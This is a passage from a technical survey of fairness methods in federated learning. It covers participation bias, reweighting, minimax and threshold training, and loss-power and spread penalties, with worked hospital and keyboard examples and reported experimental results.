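Measures defined on the two groups are the same for participants as for the people served, because they don't depend on group size, but measures across clients do. Among participants, half of the worst-served fifth belongs to the well-served group, so that fifth's accuracy looks better than it is. The model would meet a limit of 4 on the error ratio among participants but exceed it among the people served. A keyboard developer who cannot tell which phones belong to which group has to rely on measures across clients, so participation bias distorts the requirement where it is hardest to detect.

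The three-way split doesn't detect this if the held-out phones come from the same enrolled pool. They have the same 90/10 mix, so their accuracy is also 0.93 and the estimated participation gap is zero, even though the real shortfall for the people served is eight points.

The minimax guarantee of Mohri and colleagues is also limited to weighted mixes of the participating clients' distributions. If an absent client's distribution is not such a mix, its loss can exceed the highest loss in training.

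Take two hospitals whose patients again have identical measurements, so that the model comes down to one predicted probability of survival. All patients survive at the first and 80 per cent survive at the second. Minimax training chooses a probability of 0.8, with losses of 0.22 and 0.50. An absent hospital where 90 per cent survive is an equal mix of the two, and its loss is 0.36. At an absent hospital where half survive, the loss is

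$$-\tfrac12\ln 0.8-\tfrac12\ln 0.2=0.92,$$

nearly twice the worst loss in training. The difference between the best- and worst-served hospitals rises from 0.28 to 0.69 once it counts. More recent definitions often have the same restriction. The loss gap parity of Erraji and colleagues, for instance, compares only participating clients.

### Clients that are only sometimes available

Clients that do enrol still differ in how often they can train. Rahimi and Kalogerias (2025), in *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging*, ask what happens if the server simply averages whichever clients respond in each round, without knowing how likely each is to respond. They prove that the procedure converges when the losses are convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so that every local minimum is a global one. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. But what it minimises is an average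 with weights

$$p_k=\sum_{A\ni k}\frac{q(A)}{|A|},$$

where $q(A)$ is the probability that exactly the clients in the set $A$ respond, and the sum runs over the sets that include client $k$.

Suppose one hospital responds in every round and another in half of them. The first hospital has all the weight in half the rounds and a weight of 0.5 in the rest, so the average weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The second hospital responds half as often as the first but has only a third as much influence. In the earlier example of two hospitals, one with no deaths and one where half the patients died, this would raise the second hospital's loss from 0.84 to 1.11, even if both held equal numbers of records. The proof of convergence does not establish fairness, because it concerns the distorted average. It also assumes that each round's set of respondents is an independent draw from the same distribution,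 which a server outage or a public holiday would violate.

Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation*, propose a fairness measure for this setting. They use a published trace of 1,000 phones, of which 213 were charging on Wi-Fi less than 5 per cent of the time and over 600 less than half of the time. For each client they add up the reductions in loss $\Delta F_k(t)$ from the rounds in which it takes part, and divide by its long-run availability $\pi_k$:

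$$\tilde u_k(T)=\frac{1}{\pi_k}\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_k(t)\,\Delta F_k(t),$$

where $A_k(t)$ is 1 if the client takes part in round $t$ and 0 otherwise. The aim is to make $\tilde u_k$ similar for all clients.

The division means a phone available a tenth of the time counts as fairly treated if it gains a tenth as much. This makes sense for judging the server's scheduling, since the server cannot make people plug in their phones. It makes less sense as a requirement on the finished model, which the owner uses even when the phone isn't charging. The measure also leaves out anything a client gains from rounds in which others train.

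To even out participation, the server picks among the available clients with probability proportional to $1/\pi_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the fraction of the time that client $k$ is available. A phone available 5 per cent of the time gets a weight of 20 and one available half the time gets a weight of 2, so in the long run both train equally often. This works for a large phone network, where each phone trains very rarely. It cannot work if the server needs each client in a tenth of the rounds, because the first phone is available for only a twentieth of them.

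Behfar and Mortier tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 100 simulated clients over 50 rounds. Average accuracy was 80.4 per cent, compared with 67.7 per cent for a method that reweights clients by their estimated chance of participating and 60.1 per cent for the fairness method of Li and colleagues. They call the evenness near-perfect because Jain's index, which equals 1 when all clients have the same accuracy, was 0.975. The index equals $1/(1+v^2)$, where $v$ is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so 0.975 still implies a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Each client held data with only two labels, a kind of split that tends to hide how absent clients fare.

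Their version with stand-ins for missing clients estimates each missing client's gain from its last known model. It scored better on cumulative utility, but its accuracy and choice of clients were the same because the stand-ins are used in the fairness accounting but not in training. Their guarantees assume that each client's availability is stable over time, and they leave bursts of simultaneous dropout as an open problem.

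### Reweighting, and what it cannot recover

The most direct way to correct participation bias is to give more weight to the kinds of client that take part too rarely. *Who Trains Matters* (Morishita, 2026) separates two stages of selection. A client must first enrol, which depends on the type of phone and the owner's consent, and must then be available in a given round. Earlier work mostly corrected only for the second stage. A client's chance of contributing is the product of the two probabilities, and the server divides the client's update by that product.

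Suppose a million people own old phones and a million own new ones:

| | Old phones | New phones |
|---|---|---|
| Share that enrols | 20% | 80% |
| Share of enrolled phones that take part in a round | 5% | 10% |
| Phones in a round | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Weight that corrects both stages | 100 | 12.5 |
| Resulting influence | 50% | 50% |
| Weight that corrects participation only | 20 | 10 |
| Resulting influence | 20% | 80% |

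Correcting only the second stage, participation, recovers the mix of enrolled phones, but the target is the mix of owners. Morishita proves that an error in the weights leaves an excess loss that further rounds cannot remove. This loss grows with the square of the weighting error and is larger when clients' data differ more. In experiments with simulated clients, correcting only for participation beat plain federated averaging, but its results moved further from the right answer as the bias in enrolment increased. Nobody has yet shown how large the effect is in a deployed system.

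The full correction works only under two conditions. First, every kind of client must have some chance of taking part, because weighting cannot make up for updates the server never receives. Second, among clients with the same recorded characteristics, those who take part must be representative of those who don't. The server also needs records on people who never enrolled, which it rarely has.

Morishita's fallback requires only population totals, such as the number of owners with each class of phone. The server weights the enrolled clients so that their mix matches the population's. To turn a 90/10 mix into 50/50, for example, it multiplies the first group's weight by 0.56 and the second's by 5. This corrects only for the characteristics that the totals describe, and inaccurate totals can make the correction unreliable.

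Large weights also add noise. By the standard formula from survey statistics, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, a thousand phones with those weights carry about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. Under differential privacy, the noise added to hide one phone's contribution must also grow with the largest weight.

The condition that participants are typical of their kind fails when people opt out because the model serves them badly. Suppose a keyboard works well for 80 per cent of users, of whom a tenth opt out of training, and badly for 20 per cent, of whom six in ten opt out. Of every 100 users, 80 remain in training, and only 8 of those are badly served, so that group's share of participants is 10 per cent, half its share of users. *FLOSS* (Goetze, Felten and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding devices doesn't help, because the training loss converges to the average over people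 who are willing to share. The result resembles the shrinking minority in Hashimoto's model, except that these users keep using a model that learns little from them.

Goetze and colleagues use answers to occasional satisfaction prompts to estimate each user's chance of opting out. Because unhappy users may ignore the prompts too, the method also needs a characteristic that is related to satisfaction but does not directly affect whether someone shares data. They suggest processing power, but owners of slow phones may well opt out because training drains the battery, and this is hard to check with the available data. The evidence so far is a simulation of one simple classification task, in which the corrected model came close to one trained with everyone's data as the number of clients grew.

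Even perfect reweighting only makes the training mix match the population the model serves. If the people the model serves badly are a tenth of that population, they get a tenth of the weight in the average loss, so minimising that loss still favours the majority.

### Recruiting by stratum and testing on outsiders

A developer can instead set quotas, with the server dividing clients into strata, such as regions or phone price classes, and recruiting until each stratum reaches its intended number. Recruiting 500 phones from each of the two groups gives an effective sample size of 1,000, compared with 360 under reweighting. The results of Yuan and colleagues and of Filatrella and colleagues both suggest giving priority to types of client and regions that are missing altogether.

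Quotas work only if the server has each client's stratum before training, so they suit phone models and regions but rarely dialects. Rounds take longer when a quota depends on phones that seldom charge on Wi-Fi. If old phones cannot run the training at all, their owners can't be recruited until there is a smaller model. The people who agree to take part may also differ from others in their stratum, and quotas don't correct that. Recruiting hospitals means persuading a particular kind of institution to join, and the hospitals the group most lacks may have the fewest staff to spare.

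Any remedy has to be tested on held-out clients from the population the model serves, because a random sample of enrolled clients has the same bias as the rest. For a keyboard model, this could mean separately recruiting a panel of people with old phones. Running a model takes less memory than training it, so some phones that cannot train can still report a loss, using what the owner types next as the label. Such a panel has its own volunteer bias and tests only the subgroups its designers thought to include.

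Holding out a fifth of ten hospitals leaves only two for testing, far too few to estimate how the model would perform at a hospital that did not take part. The group can instead train ten times, leaving out a different hospital each time and testing on it. This is practical for the Brazilian mortality models, which needed only five rounds. It gives ten estimates, though each applies to a model trained on nine hospitals rather than the final one, and each comes from a hospital that was willing to join. To measure performance at hospitals that were not willing, someone has to test the finished model there on local records, as Zenk and colleagues did when they sent brain-tumour models to 32 institutions.

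## Training for a floor

Average-loss training gives each subgroup a fixed weight. Training for a floor adjusts the weights during training, giving more to whichever subgroup currently has the highest loss.

### A contest between a model and a set of weights

To train for the minimax aim, Mohri and colleagues give each client $k$ a weight $\lambda_k$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the problem becomes

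$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k F_k(w).$$

This describes a game with two players. One picks the model and tries to make the sum small, while the opponent picks the weights and tries to make it large. Against a fixed model, the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the worst-served client. A server that did this in every round could swing the model back and forth between clients, so agnostic federated learning (AFL), the method of Mohri and colleagues, moves both sides gradually:

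1. The clients and the server move the model a small step towards a lower weighted loss.
2. The server adds to each weight the client's loss times a step size. It then subtracts the same amount from every weight so that they add up to 1 again. If a weight would fall below zero, the server sets it to zero and takes the remainder from the others.

In the earlier example, two hospitals have identical-looking patients and equal numbers of records, but everyone survives at the first and half die at the second. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the model fully adapts to the weights in each round. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, it predicts survival with probability 0.75, and the losses are 0.29 and 0.84. At a step size of 0.5, the server adds 0.14 to the first weight and 0.42 to the second, which gives 0.64 and 0.92. These total 1.56, so the server subtracts 0.28 from each to bring the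 sum back to 1, which gives 0.36 and 0.64. The best model for those weights predicts 0.68, and the losses become 0.38 and 0.76.

| Weight updates so far | Second hospital's weight | Predicted survival | First hospital's loss | Second hospital's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
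| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Lowering the second hospital's loss by 0.14 raises the first hospital's by 0.41. Training ends with all the weight on the second hospital, because 0.69 is the lowest loss it could reach even with a model of its own. The final model predicts a 50% chance of death for every patient, including those at the first hospital, where nobody dies.

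Minimax training gives this result whatever share of the data each hospital holds. If the second hospital held only 1 per cent of the records, minimax training would still lower its loss from 2.65 to 0.69 and raise the loss on the other 99 per cent from 0.01 to 0.69. Minimax training also does not guarantee equal losses. For the earlier pair of hospitals, where 100 and 80 per cent of patients survived, the minimax model left the losses at 0.22 and 0.50, because raising the first hospital's loss further would not have lowered the second's.

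AFL takes one small step per round instead of refitting the model, and returns the average of the models from every round. For convex losses, Mohri and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss approaches the best possible value with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

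### Limiting how far the weights can move

Mohri and colleagues also propose a softer version of the contest, which subtracts a penalty from the opponent's score when the weights move away from the clients' shares of the data:

$$\mu\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{(\lambda_k-n_k/n)^2}{n_k/n}.$$

With $\mu=0$ this is the full minimax problem, and with a very large $\mu$ it is ordinary average-loss training. In the two-hospital example, $\mu=0.1$ gives weights of 0.22 and 0.78 and losses of 0.49 and 0.72. The second hospital's loss falls by 0.12, out of a possible 0.14, and the first hospital's loss rises by 0.21 instead of 0.41.

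The capped weights of the relative unfairness index work in a similar way. If no weight may exceed $1/(\alpha K)$, training minimises the mean loss of the worst-served fraction $\alpha$ of clients instead of the worst client's loss. With $\alpha=0.2$, none of the ten hospitals with losses from 0.30 to 0.90 can have more than half the total weight. But the guarantee for the worst hospital is weaker, because training can reduce the mean loss of the two worst by lowering only the 0.70 loss and leaving the 0.90 loss unchanged.

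### Fewer rounds and the drift they cause

AFL exchanges information with the clients after every small step, so a direct implementation on phones would need a few hundred thousand rounds, according to Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021) in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*. Their version lets each phone take many local steps per round, as in federated averaging, and gives weights to large groups such as countries instead of single phones. Each phone reports its total loss and number of examples for each group, under secure aggregation. This adds about four numbers per group to each phone's traffic, which is tiny compared with the model.

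The server then updates the weights by multiplication:

$$\lambda_g^{\text{next}}=\frac{\lambda_g\,e^{\gamma F_g}}{\sum_{j}\lambda_j\,e^{\gamma F_j}}.$$

With a step size $\gamma$ of 0.5, the first update in the two-hospital example gives weights of 0.43 and 0.57, a smaller change than before. Under this rule, a weight can become tiny but never zero.

The method can work against rarely available groups because the server sets a group's loss to zero in any round where the group has no examples. A group that appears in half the rounds therefore gains weight only half as fast as its loss would justify, and it needs twice the loss of a group present in every round to keep its share of the weight. This hardly matters with three big countries and 500 phones per round, but it could cancel the protection for a small dialect.

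Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi's distributionally robust federated averaging (DRFA) is another extension of AFL that reduces communication by allowing several local steps, as Papadaki and colleagues note. In DRFA the server picks clients for training with probabilities equal to their weights, so a client with a weight of 0.6 trains six times as often as one with 0.1. To update the weights, the server collects current losses from a second group of clients, chosen with equal probabilities. These clients evaluate the averaged model from a randomly chosen local step of the same round.

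Local steps bring back client drift, in which clients' copies of the model move apart, and which also distorts federated averaging. Suppose the model is one number $w$, the first client's loss is $\tfrac12 w^2$, the second's is $2(w-1)^2$, and the weights are equal. The weighted loss is lowest at 0.8. If each client takes one step of size 0.1 from there, the first moves down by 0.08 and the second moves up by 0.08, so the average stays at 0.8. After ten local steps, though, the second client is almost at its own minimum of 1, while the first has moved down to 0.28. The average is now 0.64, and over many rounds it settles at 0.60. The second client's loss there is 0.31, compared with 0.08 at the correct solution. Here the server could correct the shift by raising the second client's weight, but with many parameters, generally no choice of weights will do so.

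Sun and Wei (2022) prove in *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning* that when both sides of a minimax problem take several local steps of constant size, training also generally settles at the wrong point, even with exact gradients. Steps that shrink over time lead to the right point, but slowly.

Their correction adds an exchange at the start of each round. Every client sends the gradient of its loss at the shared model, and the server returns the average. At each local step, a client then subtracts its own starting gradient and adds the average one. At $w=0.8$ the first client's gradient is 0.8, the second's is −0.8 and the average is 0. The first client's corrected step is 0.8 − 0.8 + 0 = 0, and the second's is also 0, so the model correctly stays at $w=0.8$. Each round now takes two exchanges, but Sun and Wei prove that the error shrinks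 by a constant factor per round. The proof requires an objective that curves in the client weights as well as in the model. The plain minimax objective is linear in the client weights, so the proof doesn't cover it, though a penalty like the one with $\mu$ above would add the needed curvature.

SCAFF-PD applies drift correction to training with client weights. Its name combines Scaffold, the drift-correcting variant of federated averaging, with "primal-dual", the usual term for methods that update a model and a set of weights together.

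### Training to a fixed threshold

Minimax training keeps shifting influence to the worst-served subgroup however high the price. A developer with a threshold can stop once every subgroup meets it. For bounded group loss, Hu and colleagues solve, in its simplest form,

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\lambda}\ F(w)+\sum_{g}\lambda_g\bigl(F_g(w)-\zeta\bigr),\qquad \lambda_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g\lambda_g\le B.$$

Each multiplier $\lambda_g$ sets the penalty for group $g$'s loss exceeding the threshold $\zeta$. It rises while the loss is above the threshold and falls while it is below. A group whose loss stays well below the threshold ends up with a multiplier near zero, and then influences the model only through the average loss $F$. The clients run ordinary federated averaging on this objective for several rounds with the multipliers fixed. They also report their losses for each group, which the server uses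 to update the multipliers. Leaving out $F$, setting $\zeta$ to 0 and requiring the multipliers to add up to 1 turns the objective back into the minimax problem.

With a threshold of 0.75 in the two-hospital example, the second hospital's multiplier rises to about 0.53. The model then predicts survival with probability 0.66, and the losses are 0.41 and 0.75. The first hospital's loss has risen by 0.12, and the second's has fallen by 0.09. Minimax training would lower the second hospital's loss by a further 0.06, to 0.69, but raise the first's by another 0.28.

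No model can meet a threshold of 0.65, and the second hospital's multiplier then climbs towards the limit $B$. The algorithm is designed to return no model in such cases, but it checks the losses with some slack. It returns nothing only if some group exceeds the threshold by more than

$$\frac{M+2\nu}{B},$$

where $M$ is an upper bound on the average loss and $\nu$ measures how far training stopped from the exact solution. Suppose $M$ is 1 and $\nu$ is close to zero. With $B=10$ the slack is 0.1, and the algorithm returns a model whose loss at the second hospital is 0.69, which misses the threshold. With $B=50$ the slack is 0.02, and it returns nothing. A developer should therefore compare each group's loss with the threshold directly, and not treat a returned model as proof that it meets the requirement.

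Hu and colleagues compared setting the threshold separately at each site with setting it on each group's loss pooled across sites. The pooled threshold gave a better trade-off between error rate and worst-group loss on all three datasets they tested. One reason may be that a site with few members of a group has little data for estimating that group's loss.

### Why client weights may not reach a demographic group

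Minimax training across hospitals can fail to protect patients over 80, as the decision procedure warned. The lemma behind that warning, from Papadaki and colleagues, is a short calculation. Let $P_{gk}$ be the share of client $k$'s records that belong to group $g$, and assume that a group's data look the same at every client. Client weights $\lambda$ then give group $g$ a weight of

$$\mu_g=\sum_{k}P_{gk}\lambda_k.$$

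Suppose older patients make up 20 per cent of one hospital's patients and 40 per cent of another's. Any choice of client weights then gives older patients between 20 and 40 per cent of the total weight. If protecting them requires 70 per cent, no choice of client weights can achieve it.

Suppose all the younger patients survive, half of the older ones die, and nothing in the records shows age. Minimax training across hospitals puts all the weight on the second hospital, and the model predicts a survival probability of 0.8 for every patient. The loss is 0.36 at the first hospital and 0.50 at the second, but it is 0.22 for younger patients and 0.92 for older ones. Minimax training across age groups would reduce the older patients' loss to 0.69.

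FedMinMax, by Papadaki and colleagues, weights the groups themselves. In each round, every hospital takes one step on all its data and sends back its model and its loss for each group. The server combines the group losses across hospitals and updates one weight per group, and the hospitals multiply each record's loss by the group's weight divided by the group's share of all records. If older patients are a fifth of the records and have a weight of 0.5, each older patient's record counts 2.5 times and each younger patient's 0.625 times. With the same starting point and step sizes, this produces exactly the same model as central training. FedMinMax requires every client to take part in every round, so it suits hospitals better than phones. It also reveals more to the server, since a hospital with only one patient over 80 sends that patient's loss.

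A test with 40 simulated clients and two groups matched the lemma. Papadaki and colleagues evaluated the models with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. When every client had the same mix of groups, the worse-served group scored 0.487 under federated averaging and 0.485 under AFL, but 0.451 under FedMinMax. AFL gave that group a weight of 0.53, while FedMinMax gave it 0.999. When each client held only one group, AFL also reached 0.451. As the worse-served group improved, the better-served group's score worsened from 0.214 to 0.310.

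Using a separate weight for each group at each client gave worse results as the data were spread across more clients. In an image task that treated ten classes as groups and gave every client data from all ten, the worst group's risk under this method was 0.316 with 10 clients and 0.346 with 40. Under FedMinMax, which uses one weight per group, it stayed at about 0.31.

### A floor without group labels

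A developer without group labels can still protect the worst-served fraction $\rho$ of all records, whoever they belong to, as proposed by Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues, in *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups*. If that fraction has a mean loss of 0.9, no group that makes up at least a fraction $\rho$ of the records can have a mean loss above 0.9, including groups that nobody thought to name. The objective is

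$$(1-\epsilon)\left[c+\frac{1}{\rho}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\ell_i-c,\,0)\right]+\epsilon\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on record $i$, and training chooses the cut-off $c$ along with the model. Take five records with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, and let $\rho$ be 0.4. With $c=0.6$, only the last record exceeds the cut-off, by 0.4, and the bracket equals 0.6 + (1/0.4) × (0.4/5) = 0.8. That is the mean of the two highest losses. The second term is the average loss, so $\epsilon$ sets the trade-off between the worst-served records and everyone. Even a very small $\epsilon$ is useful, because it stops the model from neglecting the records below the cut-off for no benefit.

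All clients use the same cut-off, which the server updates by averaging the clients' proposals, just as it averages their models. A client with many badly served records therefore has many in the protected fraction, while a well-served client may have none. If each client protected its own worst fifth instead, some of the protection would go to well-served clients.

However, some of the worst-served records are those with unlucky outcomes. In the two-hospital example, a quarter of all patients died, and these patients have the highest loss whenever the predicted chance of survival is above one half. With $\epsilon=0$ and $\rho$ at one half or less, the best model gives every patient an even chance of survival, which is useless to doctors. The paper acknowledges a critical size of this kind, below which the model stops distinguishing between outcomes. With $\rho=0.8$, the prediction is 0.69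 and the losses are 0.37 and 0.77, much closer to the losses from average-loss training. A small $\rho$ makes sense only if the records contain enough information to predict the hard cases.

### What the experiments found

Mohri and colleagues tested AFL in 2019 on three tasks, each with two or three groups, using small models. In the table, perplexity is the exponential of the loss for predicting words, so lower is better.

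| Task | Worst-served group | That group, average-loss training | That group, AFL | All data, average-loss training | All data, AFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (accuracy, %) | People with doctorates | 69.6 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 80.1 |
| Type of clothing (accuracy, %) | Shirts | 71.2 | 74.5 | 81.8 | 82.3 |
| Next word (perplexity) | Written documents | 97.0 | 86.3 | 68.2 | 80.0 |

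The group with doctorates had only 413 of the 32,561 training examples. It gained 1.9 points of accuracy, while everyone else lost 2.0. At those group sizes, each additional correct prediction for someone with a doctorate comes with about 80 additional errors for other people. Only the clothing task also improved in overall accuracy, but its accuracy for shirts varied by 6 to 8 points across the 50 runs. The groups in that task were the classes to predict.

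A live test gives better evidence about a real service. Ro and colleagues trained next-word models for Google's Spanish keyboard on 1.5 million phones in three regional groups and compared federated averaging with their agnostic version of it. The table shows perplexity.

| Training | Argentina | Several other Latin American countries | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 56.0 | 50.5 | 44.2 |
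| Federated averaging on Argentinian phones only | 55.0 | 62.2 | 52.8 |
| Agnostic federated averaging | 53.4 | 60.6 | 52.2 |

Ro and colleagues count this as a success because Argentina, the worst-served region at the start, improved, and even did better than with a model trained on Argentinian phones alone. But the agnostic model failed by the minimax criterion, because the highest perplexity of the three regions rose from 56.0 to 60.6. The paper doesn't explain the rise. Which region looked worst served also depended on the measure. Under federated averaging, Argentina had the highest perplexity but also the highest accuracy, at 11.9 per cent, while the United States had the lowest accuracy, at 10.5. The agnostic model lowered the worst region's accuracy to 9.6 per cent, so it was worse for the worst region on both measures.

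Their simulations came closer to the theory. On Stack Overflow posts, the highest group perplexity fell slightly, from 53.1 to 52.7, but the better-served group's rose from 43.4 to 52.7. The best result was on handwriting, where only 500 of 3,400 writers were high-school students. Accuracy for the students rose from 82.6 to 85.7 per cent, while accuracy for the other writers fell only from 86.3 to 84.9. Minimax training seems most worthwhile when a group does badly because it has few examples, and least worthwhile when the group's outcomes are hard to predict.

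Hu and colleagues compared several methods on predicting employment from US survey data, with the 50 states as clients and two racial groups. The figures are test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Better-served group | Worse-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 75.99 | 73.75 |
| AFL | 71.93 | 67.33 |
| FedMinMax | 74.81 | 74.15 |
| Bounded group loss | 76.37 | 74.73 |

AFL did much worse than federated averaging for both groups. It normally weights clients, which here are states, so the lemma gives one reason why it didn't help the worse-served racial group, but not why it did so much worse than federated averaging. Bounded group loss did best for both groups, but its results depend heavily on two extra settings, $B$ and $\zeta$. Hu and colleagues list the lowest group accuracy for 35 combinations, and by my count only seven beat plain federated averaging. A developer who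 can't do that much tuning may get a worse model from the same method.

### Bad records, small samples and missing clients

Minimax training gives more weight to a client with a high loss, whatever the cause. Suppose that everyone at the second hospital in the two-hospital example actually survives, but a software fault records half of them as dead. The hospital's reported losses are the same as before, so the server gives the second hospital all the weight, and the first hospital's loss rises by 0.41. A hospital that deliberately overstated its loss would have the same effect.

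Poor sensors can cause a milder version of the problem. In *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Devices*, Selialia, Chandio and Anwar (2024) added noise to the images of two of five clients and trained a model with ordinary federated averaging. Before the noise, accuracy on the worst-served class was 72 per cent for every client. With the strongest noise in the comparison, it fell to 48 per cent for the two noisy clients and 61 per cent for the other three. Selialia and colleagues argue that methods that reweight groups are sensitive to such outliers, and may hurt the better-served groups by concentrating too much on the worst. Their method keeps the best-served group above a set performance level and restrains the growth of the model's parameters, which large importance weights can drive up. Capping the weights also limits the damage, and so does using loss gaps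 instead of losses, as long as someone checks whether a high loss comes from faulty records.

The second weakness is statistical. In the guarantees of Mohri and colleagues, the sampling error for a given set of weights grows with

$$\sqrt{\sum_{k}\frac{\lambda_k^2}{n_k}}.$$

For the ten hospitals, one with 4,000 records, one with 2,000 and eight with 500 each, this is 0.010 if the weights equal the data shares. If all the weight goes to one small hospital, it is 0.045, so the guarantee is 4.5 times looser. For a phone with a few dozen messages, the guarantee would be worthless. The worst loss also depends partly on chance. If a hundred clients all have a true error rate of 10 per cent and each measures its errors on 20 examples, the worst of them will typically report 5 or 6 errors, a rate of 25 or 30 per cent. The server would then shift weight to a client that the model serves as well as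 the rest. This is why Mohri and colleagues prefer clusters to single clients, and suggest grouping people by native language or messages by app.

The weights also depend on recent losses, which is a problem when only some clients take part in each round. For British English on Gboard, each phone is in only about one round in 370. If the server kept a weight for each phone, most of the losses it stored would come from a model hundreds of rounds old. Weights for a few large regions avoid this, because every round then includes enough phones from each region to measure that region's current loss.

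## Training for a small gap

Minimax training lowers the highest loss, regardless of how far below it the other losses are. Limiting the gap between losses requires an objective that also responds to the well-served clients. Methods for this still choose a weight for each client's loss in every round, and they differ mainly in whether a weight can be negative. A negative weight makes training raise that client's loss.

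### Raising each loss to a power

Li and colleagues borrowed their method, q-fair federated learning (q-FFL), from wireless networks, where an operator divides limited capacity among users and sets with a single number how evenly to do it. Their objective is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_k}{q+1}\,F_k(w)^{q+1},\qquad q\ge 0.$$

At $q=0$ this is the average loss. The gradient shows what a larger $q$ does:

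$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,F_k(w)^{q}\,\nabla F_k(w).$$

The method multiplies each client's usual weight $p_k$ by its current loss raised to the power $q$. Across the ten hospitals, whose losses range from 0.30 to 0.90, this factor is 3 times as large for the worst-served hospital as for the best-served when $q=1$, and 243 times as large when $q=5$. As $q$ grows, the highest loss dominates the sum and the method approaches minimax training.

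When $q=1$, the objective penalises both a high average loss and a wide spread, because the mean of the squared losses equals the square of the mean loss plus the variance. However, the factor $F_k^q$ cannot be negative, so lowering any client's loss while the others stay the same always improves the objective, even if this widens the spread. At the exact minimum, therefore, no other model is better for one client and no worse for the rest.

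In the earlier example of two hospitals with equal numbers of records, average-loss training gives losses of 0.29 and 0.84, and minimax training gives both hospitals a loss of 0.69. With $q=1$ the losses are 0.40 and 0.76, and with $q=5$ they are 0.53 and 0.71.

Clients can't run ordinary local training on a loss raised to a power, because it is no longer an average over their examples. In Li and colleagues' q-FedAvg algorithm, each client trains on its plain loss and multiplies its change to the model by $F_k^q$, its loss raised to the power $q$. It also sends a number that estimates how sharply the powered loss curves. The server adds up the changes and divides by the sum of those numbers, which shortens the steps where the objective curves sharply. A developer can therefore tune the step size once, at $q=0$, and reuse it for other values of $q$.

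Li and colleagues tested this in 2019 on small models. The table shows device accuracy in per cent at $q=0$ and at the value of $q$ they chose for each task.

| Task | Chosen $q$ | Average | Worst-served tenth | Best-served tenth | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 1 | 80.8 → 79.0 | 18.8 → 31.1 | 100 → 100 | 724 → 472 |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3 → 87.7 | 43.0 → 69.9 | 95.7 → 94.0 | 291 → 48 |
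| Sentiment of tweets | 1 | 65.1 → 66.5 | 15.9 → 23.0 | 100 → 100 | 697 → 509 |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1 → 52.1 | 39.7 → 42.1 | 72.9 → 69.0 | 82 → 54 |

They report an average cut in variance of 45 per cent, with a cut of 84 per cent on the vehicle task and between 27 and 35 per cent on the other three. The Shakespeare result is odd because, at $q=0.001$, a device whose loss is ten times another's gets only 0.2 per cent more weight, which can hardly explain a fall in variance of a third. The variance also differed a lot between the five random shuffles of the data (82 ± 41 before, 54 ± 27 after), so chance may account for much of the fall.

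The chosen values of $q$ range from 0.001 to 5, so a given $q$ means little outside the task it was tuned for. A written requirement should set a limit on the gap rather than a value of $q$. The developer can then train with several values of $q$ and keep the smallest that meets the limit on held-out data.

Li and colleagues also compared q-FFL with AFL, the minimax method, on two of the tasks that Mohri and colleagues had used. The q-FFL model did slightly better for the worst-served group, which AFL is designed to help. Accuracy for people with doctorates was 74.1 per cent with q-FFL and 73.0 with AFL, and accuracy for shirts was 74.2 and 71.4. Both differences are smaller than AFL's variation between runs. A larger $q$ raised accuracy for shirts to 74.7 per cent, but accuracy for T-shirts was then 78.7, compared with 85.9 under average-loss training.

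A more recent test suggests that moderate values of $q$ work best. Erraji and colleagues trained a convolutional image classifier on handwritten characters from EMNIST, with ten clients whose data differed greatly. Average accuracy was 84.4 per cent under federated averaging, 83.5 at $q=1$ and 76.5 at $q=5$. The largest loss gap was 0.29 under federated averaging, 0.10 at $q=1$ and 0.39 at $q=5$.

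### Penalties on the spread

A developer can also add the spread to the average loss directly. Yue, Nouiehed and Al Kontar (2023), in *GIFAIR-FL*, penalise the absolute difference in loss between every pair of groups. If each client is its own group, the objective is

$$\sum_{k}p_kF_k(w)+\lambda\sum_{i<j}\left|F_i(w)-F_j(w)\right|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Client $k$ then has the weight $p_k+\lambda r_k$, where $r_k$ is the number of clients with a lower loss minus the number with a higher one. For the ten hospitals, with equal $p_k$ and $\lambda=0.005$, the worst-served hospital gets a weight of 0.145 and the two best-served get 0.06 each. Only the order matters. The hospital at 0.90 would have the same weight if its loss were 0.71, because the next hospital is at 0.70.

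Yue and colleagues limit $\lambda$ so that every weight stays positive. For the two hospitals the limit is 0.5, at which the method becomes minimax training. With $\lambda=0.2$ the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, and the losses are 0.43 and 0.74. To save communication, the server ranks clients by the losses of their locally trained copies of the model before averaging those copies. The ranking can therefore differ from the one under the shared model.

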